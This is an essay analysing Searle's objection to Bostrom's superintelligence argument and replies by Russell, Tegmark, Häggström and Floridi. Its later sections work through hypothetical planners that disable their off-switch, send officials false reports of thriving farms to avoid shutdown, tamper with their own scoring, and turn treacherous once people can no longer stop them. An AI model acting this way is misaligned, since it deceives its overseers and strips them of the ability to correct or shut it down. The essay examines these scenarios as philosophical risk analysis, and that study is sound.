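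The more serious charge against Searle is that he left out Bostrom's claim that his own argument does not require machines to have minds. Searle should have told his readers this, because his whole objection is that machines lack minds. In *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) complained, without naming anyone, of a tendency "to assimilate any complex new idea to a familiar cliché". He also treats thinking there as a matter of performance, and expects machines to become better at it than people, just as they are already stronger and faster than any animal.

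Searle could reply that declaring neutrality on page 22 does not keep an author neutral later, and that the two disclaimers do not help if some later step of the argument works only for machines with real desires. Bostrom does depart from neutrality in one place. In the Reddit session he lists three ways in which a superintelligence could go wrong, and one of them is "mind crime", which is harm to conscious minds inside the machine, for example if it runs detailed simulations of people and then deletes them. This requires that a computer can produce consciousness, so if Searle is right about computers, they cannot commit mind crime. The other two failures harm people outside the machine. In "perverse instantiation" the machine carries out an instruction in a way that the people who gave it would hate, and in "infrastructure profusion" it turns more and more of the world into equipment for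 reaching its goal.

Vinding argues that the definition cannot be neutral. An entity that had never felt anything, he says, would not know what suffering is like, so it could not make an informed judgment about whether reducing suffering has moral priority. Nor could it report what a state of consciousness is like, which the science of mind requires. He concludes that an unconscious machine could not outperform the best people in practically every field. If he is right, the machine would not meet the definition, but it might still be far better than people at engineering and strategy, the abilities that matter if it competes with them for resources.

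### Functional goals

Bostrom's argument requires machines to have goals, but functional goals are enough. We can identify a system's functional goal by changing the circumstances and seeing which outcome it still steers towards. For example, if you hold a bag of ice against a thermostat's sensor, the heating will stay on until the room is stifling. The thermostat's functional goal is therefore a certain temperature at the sensor rather than a comfortable room, although the two usually coincide. The designer wanted a comfortable room, but that doesn't change how the device responds to the ice.

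Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, defines having a goal in terms of behaviour that is "more easily explained via its effect than via its cause". His example is a heat-seeking missile, and he remarks that someone being chased by one would probably not be reassured by the thought that machines can't have goals. Searle could object that an explanation is easy or hard *for somebody*, which makes the missile's goal look observer-relative. The functional definition avoids this objection because the missile turns left when the aircraft banks left, whether or not anyone finds its behaviour easy to explain.

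The missile is also an imperfect example because somebody fired it at that aircraft. Its functional goal therefore matches a real human motive, and Searle already allows that people can build machines to kill. A missile that veers from its target toward the hot engines of a passing airliner is closer to what Bostrom fears, since nobody wanted it to do that.

In Tegmark's other example, you ask a robot for a perfect Italian dinner, and it looks up recipes, finds the supermarket, pays the cashier and grates the Parmesan. The robot works out these subgoals itself from the goal you gave it. Russell also traces a machine's goals back to people. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2022) summary, Russell holds that machines have no objectives of their own and that people have to define objectives for them. Searle would agree with that. Russell thinks such machines are dangerous anyway, because people cannot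 write down their objectives completely and correctly.

### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the best-known account of why people describe machines as having beliefs and desires. He distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you calculate its behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, you assume that it will work as its makers intended, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at the time you set. From the intentional stance, you treat it as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will do whatever is rational given them. Anyone who plays against a chess computer takes the intentional stance. You cannot calculate the computer's voltages and have probably never read its program, but you expect it to take your queen if you leave the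 piece undefended.

Taking the intentional stance commits you to thinking that the machine's behaviour is regular enough for such predictions to come true, even in positions you have never seen. You don't have to think that the machine feels anything, or that it contains a sentence like "I want the queen". Dennett goes further and holds that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs, and that there is no deeper fact about whether they are genuine. Searle rejects this. He calls such descriptions "as-if" intentionality and compares them to saying that a lawn is thirsty. But both would expect the computer to take the queen, and Bostrom's argument depends only on such predictions.

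The intentional stance has limits. It works for the chess computer because the program steers towards checkmate from almost any position. Other systems may steer towards different outcomes in different circumstances, and then we can't predict what they will do from a single goal. Whether future machines will have functional goals stable and broad enough for Bostrom's purposes is an empirical question.

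The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) raised a related complaint in a lecture at Gresham College. He noted that Bostrom concedes that his preliminary definition of superintelligence is vague, and objected that Bostrom calls AI dangerous without "any detailed diagnosis of the methods, goals and successes of AI". Wilks pointed out that Joseph Weizenbaum also warned people about a program, his chatbot ELIZA, but had built it first. This is a better objection than Searle's because it concerns what engineers are likely to build and does not depend on whether the result has a mind.

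### Good decisions for a misstated objective

In November 2014, a month after Searle's review appeared, Russell replied to Brooks and other sceptics on the website Edge. In a passage that MIRI reprints, he wrote that the main concern "is not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By a high-quality decision he means one with high expected utility. For each available action *a*, the system considers the possible outcomes *o*, multiplies the utility of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

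EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. A human designer presumably supplies the utility function U. The calculation contains no check on whether U captures what people care about, and Russell thinks human values are at best very difficult to pin down.

Russell observed in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that the variables an objective omits will often end up at extreme values. For example, a planning program might have 100 units of land to divide between factories, *f*, and farms, *a*. Its objective counts only manufactured goods, and each unit of factory land produces 10 of them. The program therefore maximises 10*f*, subject to *f* + *a* = 100, with neither number below zero. The objective omits *a*, and converting a unit of farmland to factories always adds 10 goods, so the best plan has no farms (*f* = 100, *a* = 0).

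People need both goods and food. Suppose, for illustration, that their welfare is *f* × *a*, which is zero if they have no factories or no farms.

| Factories | Farms | Program's objective (10*f*) | People's welfare (*f* × *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 60 | 40 | 600 | 2,400 |
| 70 | 30 | 700 | 2,100 |
| 80 | 20 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 | 900 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

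Each row adds 100 goods to the objective. Losing the first ten units of farmland lowers people's welfare by 100 points, and losing the last ten lowers it by 900. A weak planner that converted only ten units would do little harm, and its owners might well be pleased with the extra goods. A stronger planner with the same objective would starve them, which is why Russell worries about systems that make *good* decisions.

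The argument's premises are that land is limited, people need farms, the objective leaves out farms, the program finds the best plan, and someone or something carries it out. None of these premises is about what the program experiences. A human planner with the same instructions would probably stop to ask about food, so a mind might have prevented the disaster.

Russell says "often" because the result depends on the details. The farms disappear because they compete with factories for the same land. If they stood on marshland where nobody could build a factory, removing them would gain nothing. Some farms also survive if the factories need workers. Suppose one unit of farmland feeds the workers for four units of factories, so that *f* cannot exceed 4*a*. The optimum is then 80 units of factories and 20 of farms. These farms feed only the factory workers, and the program would remove them as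 soon as the factories could run without workers.

The designers could add a rule that farms must have at least 40 units, and the program would then choose 60 units of factories and 40 of farms. But each correction protects only what somebody remembered to include. If people also care about woodland and nobody mentioned it, the best plan would still have no woodland.

Russell compares the problem to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which people get exactly what they ask for. Midas is the best comparison here because the golden touch, unlike a genie, has no mind and can't bear a grudge. It turns his food to gold because he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold.

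Russell was responding to Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier asks us to imagine that someone works out how to 3D-print cheap assassination drones. He says it would make no difference whether teenagers, terrorists, an AI or even a random process sent them out, because the harm comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. He concludes that worrying about AI is a distraction from controlling the drones.

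Lanier therefore agrees with Russell that a machine can do harm without a mind, but he also thinks the quality of its decisions hardly matters. That is hard to believe, because a random process would send many of its drones into empty fields and, unlike a capable planner, would not change tactics when people put up nets. Lanier is right that restricting dangerous equipment helps no matter who or what controls it.

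### Effects that do not depend on consciousness

Four years before Searle's review, Chalmers (2010) made a more general version of Russell's point in *The Singularity*. He calls a machine "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, if it exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Like Bostrom, he expects AI+ to lead quickly to AI++ unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents this.

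Chalmers thinks Searle is wrong about minds. He thinks a system that reproduced a brain's computational structure, as well as its outputs, would also reproduce the important inner aspects of the mind. But he measures intelligence by behaviour alone so that his argument does not depend on this view.

Chalmers concludes that superintelligent behaviour would transform the world, with or without a mind behind it. That seems right, but a transformation need not be a catastrophe. The possible results he lists include a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty, as well as an end to the human race. Getting from his conclusion to Bostrom's also requires something like Russell's premise about badly stated objectives.

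Hibbard points out that Google has worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe, although nobody suspects the cars of malice. He expects much greater danger from computers that run the whole world economy and provide constant companionship to everyone. One problem he considers is "wireheading", a term from experiments in which animals could stimulate the reward centres of their own brains. A computer might tamper with its own observations, or with the source of approval for its actions, for example by modifying the people who approve them. If the land planner's score came from satellite photographs, it could raise the score by painting factory roofs on the fields. If the score came from officials' ratings, it could change the officials, much as Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, says social-media algorithms already change their users.

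Hibbard claims only that malicious motivation is irrelevant to "many" of the dangers. He also expects people to use superintelligent machines to compete with one another, and to be careless about safety while they do. Searle could agree with him about that danger, because the motives are human.

Tegmark makes the strongest statement about consciousness in any of the books, calling it "irrelevant to AI risk", although he finds it interesting enough to give it a chapter. If a driverless car hits you, he says, it makes no difference to you whether the car feels anything. He worries about competence, and compares humanity to ants on land that is about to be flooded for a hydroelectric project, whose engineer has nothing against ants. Bensinger makes a similar point with invasive species, which can drive their competitors to extinction without hating them if they are better at seizing limited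 resources.

Russell says less about consciousness. Vernon, in *AI and forgetting being human*, a review of *Human Compatible*, quotes him as writing that "we really do know nothing, so I'm going to say nothing". Russell adds that no one in AI is working on making machines conscious. He also defines machine intelligence without mentioning consciousness, as the extent to which we can expect machines' actions to achieve their objectives.

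Tegmark's "irrelevant" is a little too strong, because consciousness would matter to the risk if it affected what machines could do. Bensinger admits that we cannot rule this out. An AI might need something like human consciousness to plan and to understand other minds as well as people do. In that case, evidence that machines cannot be conscious would also be evidence that they will not become so capable. It would make dangerous machines seem less likely, but it would not change the explanation of why they would be dangerous. Bensinger compares AIs with bears. You can predict what a bear will do without knowing whether it is conscious. If you learned that it was, you would have more reason to treat it kindly but no obvious reason to change your safety precautions.

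### The argument without mental words

The critics' complaint about vocabulary is fair. Bostrom titles a chapter "The Superintelligent Will", writes that a machine would have a "reason" to eliminate threats to itself, and calls one of his most alarming scenarios the "treacherous turn". Words like "wants" and "deceives" can lead readers to imagine a schemer with a human mind. If Bostrom's argument needs only functional goals, each step should still hold when restated without these words.

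| Mental description | Translation | What the machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| It wants paperclips | Its workings steer towards more paperclips across varied circumstances | A stable functional goal |
| It believes that people will switch it off | It has an internal model that predicts this, and the prediction affects its outputs | A model that covers people |
| It has a reason to prevent this | Actions that prevent it lead to more paperclips | Access to such actions |
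| It deceives people | It selects outputs that give people false beliefs, because this leads to more paperclips | A model of how people react |
| It turns treacherous | It cooperates while people can stop it and acts against them when they cannot | A way to tell these situations apart, and a goal that extends beyond the present one |

Searle could object that "model" and "predicts" are mental words too. The argument can be stated without them, because it requires only that the machine has physical states that vary with its surroundings and affect what it does next.

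Bostrom's first two steps are easy to restate in terms of behaviour. Superintelligence is a matter of performance, apart from the exceptions that Vinding raises. The orthogonality thesis becomes the claim that a highly capable system could be built to steer towards nearly any outcome. Bostrom's distinction between final and instrumental goals also shows up in behaviour, although it may seem to need a mind because it concerns what an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine that gathers energy only to make paperclips will stop when more energy would no longer produce more paperclips, whereas a machine whose final goal is to gather energy will carry on.

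Instrumental convergence also still holds, as the land planner example shows. Suppose that officials will switch the planner off when the factories reach 60 units, leaving it with 600 goods, and that disabling the switch would use up 50 goods. If the planner disabled the switch, it could convert all the land and end up with 1,000 − 50 = 950 goods. It would therefore disable the switch, by the same calculation that led it to remove the farms and without any fear of death. If disabling the switch used up more than 400 goods, the planner would leave it alone.

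In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell says we can't "just switch it off" any more than we can beat the Go program AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. This assumes that the machine can make countermoves, as AlphaGo can on the board. A planner that could not reach the switch, either directly or by influencing people, could not make any countermoves, however good its calculations were.

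Bostrom needs to assume little more to explain how a machine could deceive people. Suppose that the planner could keep the officials away by sending them reports of thriving farms, which would use up 5 goods. That would leave it with 995, which is better than disabling the switch. The plan depends on the officials having false beliefs, and Searle does not deny that people have minds. Perhaps the planner wouldn't be lying, because a liar intends to mislead and, on Searle's view, a computer intends nothing.

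The treacherous turn is the hardest case. Bostrom suggests that a machine might cooperate for as long as people could stop it, then act against them once they no longer could. Until then, the machine would appear safe in every test. A refrigerator light is similar. It is on whenever the door is open, so someone who could only check it that way might conclude that it was always on. The light has a disposition that this kind of inspection cannot reveal, but it is not treacherous.

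However, an engineer fitted the switch in the refrigerator door. In Bostrom's scenario nobody builds the condition in, so it has to emerge from the machine's own planning. The machine must therefore distinguish whether people can stop it and predict what they would do in either case. It also needs a goal for which later gains count, because a planner whose score became final at the end of each test would gain nothing by waiting.

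Everyday psychology makes these requirements easy to miss. When we hear that a machine wants land and knows that people will object, we expect it to hide its plans, because a person would. The translation does not by itself justify that expectation. Each requirement in the right-hand column of the table is a claim about what engineers will build, and Bostrom has to defend it with evidence about machines. His argument does not depend on the mental words, but they can make its premises seem more certain than they are. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that future systems will have such far-reaching goals, such accurate models of people or so much access to the world, but Searle's claim that they would have no real beliefs or desires is not a reason to doubt any of these things.

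## Replies that accept Searle's view of computers

Some of Searle's critics agree that computers have no minds but argue that this doesn't make them safer. *What A Computer Can't Know, Its Owner Does*, written by an engineer, argues that Searle has proved that machines can never "want" to destroy humanity, but has forgotten that "in the real world, to put it bluntly, mistakes happen". Floridi shares many of Searle's beliefs about computers and considers superintelligence laughably implausible, but agrees that if one appeared, "we would be in deep trouble". Both writers accept that computers have no motives but reject step 4 of Searle's argument, that only a real motive can threaten us.

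Häggström gives the most detailed reply of this kind in his third post for Oxford University Press's blog. He does not find the Chinese room argument convincing, but grants it to show that Searle's conclusion about a robot uprising does not follow from it.

### Häggström's dilemma

The argument concerns a whole brain emulation, a program that copies the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. It runs as follows:

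1. A program on a silicon chip might, in principle, duplicate the complete outward behaviour of a woman's brain.
2. If Searle is right, this duplicate has no real consciousness, beliefs or desires.
3. It must still contain computational structures that make it look as if it had them, and these structures correspond to the states of her brain that are her real beliefs and desires. Häggström calls them z-beliefs and z-desires.
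4. The woman can form new beliefs and desires, so the duplicate can form new z-beliefs and z-desires.
5. A person can come to desire the end of humanity, so the duplicate can form the z-desire to wipe humanity out.

The "z" stands for "zombie", philosophers' word for a being that behaves just like a person but experiences nothing. Häggström adapted the terminology from a 1994 paper by Todd Moody. In one of his examples, a woman comes to believe that Manchester United will win next year's Premier League and wants to see it happen. Her zombie duplicate forms the corresponding z-belief and z-desire, and would presumably try to buy a season ticket.

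Häggström says that Searle has already admitted that programs can match human behaviour, so Searle must either accept that a computer with no real motives could set about killing everyone or take the admission back. To take it back, he needs a reason to think that programs cannot match human behaviour. The Chinese room does not give him one, because the man in the room answers perfectly.

Step 3 is the weakest, because two machines can behave alike but work differently inside. In principle, a machine could look up all the woman's responses in an astronomically large table, and nothing in the table would correspond to her hopes for Manchester United. Häggström avoids this by choosing an emulation, which copies how her brain is organised as well as what it does. But his conclusion hardly needs step 3. If the woman would have released a deadly virus, a machine that duplicates her behaviour will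 release it too, whether it uses z-desires or a table.

The emulation is not especially dangerous, since most people who wanted humanity gone could not bring that about, and neither could a computer that merely matched one of them. But it shows that hostile behaviour doesn't require a real desire. Unlike Bostrom's paperclip machine, it also covers the word "maliciously" in Searle's phrase "maliciously motivated superintelligence", because the duplicate of a spiteful person would have z-spite and would treat people as that person would.

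### What Searle conceded about behaviour

Searle made several concessions about silicon, but not all of them give Häggström the one he needs. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle wrote that for all we know it might be possible to produce a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. *Searle on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes a similar passage from Searle's paper "Minds and Brains Without Programs", in which he calls it "a factual question" whether chips, transistors or even beer cans could duplicate the causal powers of neurons, and denies only that a machine could do so solely by running a program.

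These two passages are about whether some other material could produce real thought. A machine made of such material would have real desires, so nobody would need to speak of z-desires. But Häggström needs Searle to concede that a machine that does not think could still behave like a person.

Searle assumes as much in the Chinese room. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the 1980 paper that introduced it, he supposes that the man's written answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes another version, in which Searle follows a program that "simulated the behavior of a Chinese speaker" and still doesn't come to understand Chinese. However, he could suppose this for the sake of argument without believing it possible, and answering written questions is only a small part of what people do.

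In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagines that your brain is failing and that doctors replace it, piece by piece, with silicon chips. In one version, your conscious experience gradually shrinks to nothing while your outward behaviour stays the same. During the process, the doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice say that you see a red object.

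Searle tells this story to show that behaviour and consciousness can vary independently. He presents it as something we can imagine and doesn't predict that surgeons will ever do it. The chips also replace neurons instead of running a program that copies them. But in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he says that a computer could obviously simulate the brain's operations. Together, the two passages support Häggström's report, at least for what is possible in principle.

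These replies also make it hard for Searle to take back the admission, because his wider case against judging minds by what they do requires behaviour and consciousness to be separable. That case matters far more to him than his quarrel with Bostrom. It would not help him to insist, as he does elsewhere, that people's conscious desires cause their actions, because a different cause can have the same effect. His own example of the artificial heart, which pumps blood without any muscle, shows this.

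### Rooks on the c-file

Häggström expects some readers to find brain emulation too speculative, so he repeats the argument with chess programs, the best of which far surpass the strongest grandmasters. Such a program scores positions much as Deep Blue did, with an evaluation function that contains many adjustable numbers. The program sets these numbers by playing many fast games against versions of itself and keeping the values that seem to win.

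A much simplified program shows how this can produce a new preference. Suppose its evaluation function is

V = *m* + *w* × *d*

where *m* is its lead in material, counted in pawns. The term *d* is 1 if it has doubled its rooks on the c-file (placed both on the third column of the board) while the pawns stand in a certain formation, and 0 otherwise. The weight *w* starts at zero, so the program is indifferent to where its rooks stand. It then plays a thousand quick games against a copy of itself in which *w* is 0.4, and the copy wins most of them. A further copy with *w* at 1.5 does badly, because it keeps giving up pawns to get its rooks into place. The program therefore settles on 0.4.

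With the pawns in the right formation, the program now has to compare three moves:

| Move | *m* | *d* | V before tuning (*w* = 0) | V after tuning (*w* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the king one square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bring the second rook to the c-file | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Capture a pawn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Before tuning, the program did not favor the rook move over the king move. After tuning it favors the rook move, although it will still capture the pawn if it can. If the opponent blocks the rook's path, the program will look for another route, as long as this gives up less than 0.4 of a pawn. Doubling the rooks is now a minor functional goal, and the size of *w* measures its strength.

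The numbers here are invented. The example is also too simple, because the programmers must have thought of doubled rooks to include *d* in the formula. Häggström has subtler effects in mind, in which many tuned numbers together give a higher score to a combination that nobody singled out. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, is a better example. Its designers gave it the rules of chess but no hand-written evaluation function, and it learned how to value positions entirely by playing against itself.

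On Searle's view, a chess program does not really choose, play or want anything, so all of these words should have a "z" in front of them. Häggström describes winning as the program's "ultimate z-desire" and doubling the rooks as a further z-desire that it formed without explicit instructions. He finds the prefix "utterly inconsequential". The opponent has to defend the c-file whether the program has desires or only z-desires.

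### From rooks to paperclips

Häggström then turns to Bostrom's paperclip machine. Once superintelligent, it works out that people will get in the way of turning the Milky Way into paperclips, and forms an instrumental desire to wipe them out. Searle would say this cannot happen because the machine has no desires. Häggström replies that chess programs have no desires in Searle's sense either, yet they already form z-desires that nobody gave them. He asks why a far more capable machine could not form one about people.

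This is a good question to put to Searle, since a program plainly can acquire new functional goals without having real desires. But the chess program is not evidence that the paperclip machine is likely, because the two get their new goals in different ways. The chess program acquired its preference for doubled rooks by trial and error over a great many games, and losing did it no harm. A paperclip machine could not use repeated trials to learn whether exterminating humanity, or which method of doing so, produces the most paperclips. It would have to predict this correctly, possibly at the first attempt.

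Looking ahead is therefore a better parallel than tuning. A chess program can sacrifice its queen in a position it has never encountered because it calculates that the sacrifice leads to checkmate. Nobody wrote that sacrifice in, and the program did not need to practise it. But the calculation works so well because the rules of chess are exact and both players can see every piece. Predicting what several billion people will do is much harder, and a sceptic might reasonably doubt that any machine could do it well enough.

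A chess program's goals also concern only the board. However strong it becomes, it will not overheat the room to distract its opponent, because its calculations include only pieces and squares. Bostrom's machine needs a model of the world that includes people and what they might do to stop it. Häggström assumes it has such a model when he calls it superintelligent, which is fair in a reply to Searle, who was not disputing how capable machines might become.

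Häggström ends by imagining Searle telling everyone not to worry because the machine has only a z-desire to kill them, though he doubts Searle would have time to say so. Häggström also accuses Searle of confusing desires with z-desires. That charge is unfair, because few philosophers have insisted on the difference more firmly than Searle, but Searle is wrong to think that the difference protects us.

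### Are z-desires only a way of talking?

Searle could reply that z-desires do not exist. The machine contains electronic states, and "z-desire" is merely our name for some of them, so Häggström has treated a convenient description as a thing that could do harm.

Searle's grounds for this come from his theory of mind, which the philosopher Paul Churchland summarises in his London Review of Books review of Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. According to Searle, a state has genuine intentionality only if it is conscious or could become conscious, for example through memory or prompting. In his view, thermostats, sunflowers and computers have no conscious states, so they have only "as if" intentionality. Explanations of their behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires are metaphors, and the literal explanation has to come from physics, biology or some other science that does not mention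 what states are about.

In the chess case, the literal explanation is roughly that the machine stores a number, 0.4, as a pattern of electric charge. When the machine evaluates a position with doubled rooks, that charge affects the currents in its circuits, which affect the move that appears on the screen. This explanation includes neither desires nor their "z" counterparts, but the rook still moves to the c-file. Searle can explain the paperclip machine's behavior in the same way, but people would still die.

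The word "only" is also wrong. We can describe the program however we like, but not every description fits. If someone said that it had a z-desire to keep its rooks in the corners, a few games would prove them wrong. Similarly, saying that a young sunflower "wants" the light may be a metaphor, but a gardener who takes it as a guide will correctly expect the plant to turn towards the sun.

Dennett had objected to the distinction in a letter to The New York Review of Books, where he called the intentionality of machines "just artificial intentionality, and none the worse for that". Häggström's argument does not depend on whether Dennett or Searle is right, since keeping or dropping the "z" does not change any prediction.

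### Are the machine's aims its designers' aims?

Searle could also reply that a designed system has only its designers' aims. Levine comes close to this when he groups computers with fires and nuclear reactions, as tools that people can misuse. The psychologist Roy Baumeister makes the point more fully in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015). He says that people make thinking machines from blueprints and theories, as extensions of the human mind, and that computers are not dangerous in the way that snakes and hired killers are. He allows one exception, for a tool that rebelled and acted as an independent agent.

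The chess program seems at first to fit this reply. Its programmers wanted it to win, and doubled rooks help it win. Someone could say that the rook move serves the programmers' aim even though they never thought of that move, just as a good employee serves the firm's aims in ways the owner never thought of.

But suppose that doubled rooks help only in the one-minute games the program played while tuning itself, because a hurried opponent overlooks the threat. The programmers then enter it in a tournament with five-hour games. Its opponents see the threat, the rooks get stuck on the c-file, and the program loses. It goes on doubling its rooks in the next round because *w* is still 0.4. This tendency serves nobody's aim. To predict the move, you need to know the value of *w*, because you would get the move wrong if you reasoned from the programmers' sincere wish to win the tournament.

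In the paperclip example, "the designers' aims" is ambiguous. It can mean what the designers wrote down, which was to make as many paperclips as possible, and the machine does pursue their aims in this sense when it kills them. It can also mean what they wanted, which was presumably a profitable factory and a long life, and the machine's behaviour does not express those aims. Searle needs the second meaning to show that only bad people make machines dangerous, but he can be sure that a machine's behaviour matches its designers' aims only in the first sense.

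Baumeister's exception does not cover the chess program or the paperclip machine, because neither rebels against anyone. Each takes the option that its evaluation favours, and it can do something its makers would hate without becoming independent of what they wrote, so a factory owner who looked out for signs of rebellion would see none.

### Bringsjord and Pietarinen

The academic exchange about Searle's review began with a three-page reply by Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The publication list of his laboratory, the RAIR Lab (2022), gives its title as "A Refutation of Searle on Bostrom (re: Malicious Machines) and Floridi (re: Information)". The reply appeared in the APA newsletter on philosophy and computers, one issue after Floridi's essay. The title indicates that Bringsjord rejects Searle's criticisms of both Bostrom on malicious machines and Floridi on information.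 It is unclear from the title whether he attacked step 4, as Häggström did, or an earlier step.

Pietarinen, then at Tallinn University of Technology, answered Bringsjord in October 2016 at a conference on social robots in Aarhus. The subtitle of his paper calls it a refutation of Bringsjord's refutation. The abstract states Pietarinen's position in three claims without repeating Bringsjord's argument.

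Pietarinen's first claim is that Turing machines cannot compute "consequential information not linked with observations of its output". Turing machines are the simple imaginary computers that Turing used to define what any computer can compute. The second claim is that Bostrom and Floridi both presuppose, without saying so, a "universalism of meaning". The third is that information is a property of signs, which are linked with the minds that interpret them, so a theory of information needs a theory of signs, or semiotics.

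The third claim is close to Searle's view that information in a computer is observer-relative. It bears on his dispute with Floridi over what information is. Its relevance to Bostrom is much less clear and depends on what "consequential" means in the first claim.

Pietarinen may mean that a computer's output has no meaning until somebody interprets it. A chess program would then produce only shapes on a screen, which become moves when a player reads them as moves. Häggström could accept this without changing his argument, since meaning would be one more thing the program lacks, and the "z" already covers it.

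Alternatively, the claim may be that the output has no important *consequences* unless somebody observes it. That would contradict Bostrom, but it is false, since even a washing machine cleans clothes when nobody is watching.

The charge about universal meaning is also hard to apply to Bostrom, who leaves open whether a machine could have true intentionality. Pietarinen would have to find a later step where the argument depends on what the machine's symbols mean rather than what they cause it to do. The abstract identifies no such step and does not mention motives, malice or danger. It defends Searle's view of information, which Häggström was willing to grant.

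### The spell-checker and the chess program

In July 2022, Forumite, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether Bostrom had ever replied to Searle. The forum's readers belong to a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of them see AI as a leading threat. Forumite pointed out that if Searle was right, a great many of them were wasting their time and energy.

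The commenter rgb first wrote, from memory, that if Searle was repeating his old argument that machines lack understanding however well they behave, it had little relevance to AI safety work. After finding a free copy of the review, rgb corrected this impression, because Searle does consider the objection that appropriate behaviour might be enough. But rgb still found Searle's answer unconvincing and had trouble seeing exactly what the argument was.

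The commenter rgb thought Searle's spell-checker comparison too weak to rule out psychological states in every computational system. The same comment also argued, closer to Häggström's criticism, that the comparison certainly does not show that computers could never have the "motivation" to pursue the wrong goals "in the sense that Bostrom needs". The quotation marks around "motivation" serve the same purpose as Häggström's "z".

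A spell-checker is a convenient example for Searle because it lacks motivation in both senses. It compares each word with a list and underlines the ones that are missing. If you ignore the red line, it does not try another way to get you to correct the word. A reader thinking about spell-checkers will naturally agree that computers have no motives and are harmless, and may not notice that these are separate conclusions. The chess program shows the difference, because it may have no more inner life than the spell-checker, but it searches for another route to your king if you block one.

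## Floridi's argument that superintelligence is implausible

Floridi agrees with Searle that computers understand nothing, but his objection to Bostrom is about whether superintelligence is plausible, not whether it would have motives. He accepts that a superintelligence would be dangerous, so Häggström's z-desires and the other replies to Searle do not answer his objection.

### The two churches

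In his 2015 newsletter essay, Floridi divides the debate between two "Churches", the Singularitarians and the AItheists. Singularitarians take their name from the "technological singularity", the supposed moment when machines overtake people. He attributes three dogmas to them: an artificial superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, it may well come to dominate humanity, and the present generation has a primary responsibility to prevent it or make sure it is benign. AItheists, who disbelieve this, answer that AI is just computers, which merely process symbols and so cannot think, know or be conscious. They conclude that AI does not exist and therefore cannot cause any problems.

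The first label fits Bostrom badly, since he does not claim that AI will reach human ability soon. In an expanded version of the essay, *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi (2022) loosens the first dogma to the belief that superintelligence is "likely or at least not impossible". This definition covers Bostrom, but it also covers Floridi, who says in the same article that true AI is logically possible.

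Floridi names Searle as an AItheist, and half of the description fits. Searle does hold that computers only manipulate symbols, but he never concluded that they cause no problems, and he imagined people programming robots to kill. The 2022 article also lists Searle's review, "What Your Computer Can't Know", among works with titles about what computers cannot do. That title is about what computers can't know, and Searle set no limit on what they can do.

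Searle misread Floridi too. Floridi says Searle's review portrayed him as a believer in true AI and a metaphysician who thinks reality consists of information. In his letter, Floridi replied that, like Kant, he does not know what the world is like in itself. He claims only that people now understand it in terms of information, for example when they treat DNA as a code. Searle answered in The New York Review of Books by quoting the book's statement that "what is real is informational and what is informational is real". But the sentence before it makes this conditional on our first interpreting reality informationally. Searle's misreading is partly excusable because, he reports, Floridi cites Hegel's grand claim about the rational and the real as a predecessor.

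Searle added that if Floridi's claim is only about how we conceptualize the world, it is trivial, because every accurate conceptualization gives us information. This confuses getting information from a concept with thinking of something *as* information. A medieval farmer's idea of inheritance gave him information about his sheep, but he did not think of inheritance as information. Biologists now do, and that change is a substantial fact about the history of ideas.

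Little of this bears on Bostrom. In the letter's most relevant sentence, which Searle did not answer, Floridi writes that the pressing problem is not whether digital systems can think but "what our environments are gradually enabling them to achieve". The sentence also appears in *Luciano Floridi responds to NYROB review of The Fourth Revolution*.

### From possible to likely

Floridi compares warning about superintelligence to warning about the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. We would be in even deeper trouble if the Horsemen appeared, but nobody plans for that. The comparison works only if superintelligence is about as unlikely as the Horsemen.

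To show that superintelligence is implausible, Floridi separates two uses of "could". Someone who already feels unwell and says "I could be sick tomorrow" is describing a real prospect. Someone who says "I could be a butterfly that dreams it's a human being" means only that the idea contains no contradiction. In 2022 he added Bertrand Russell's example of a teapot that orbits the sun between Earth and Mars and is too small for any telescope to find. The fact that nobody can disprove the teapot's existence is no reason to believe in it.

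Floridi is right that the absence of a contradiction is not evidence that superintelligence is plausible, but Bostrom offers more than that. Nobody has found a teapot in orbit, whereas several billion human brains show that matter can be organised into general intelligence. This does not prove that engineers will manage it with silicon, but it makes superintelligence more like Floridi's example of a plausible possibility, falling ill, than his example of a merely logical one, being a butterfly.

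Floridi also makes a stronger claim than he needs to. He criticizes experts who say that such machines are "not yet" possible, or not for a long time. If that were true of the Terminator, he writes, we should panic immediately. He therefore has to argue that superintelligence will not happen, not just that it is remote, and he compares it to a calculation that would take longer than the life of the universe. Most of his reasons support only a weaker claim.

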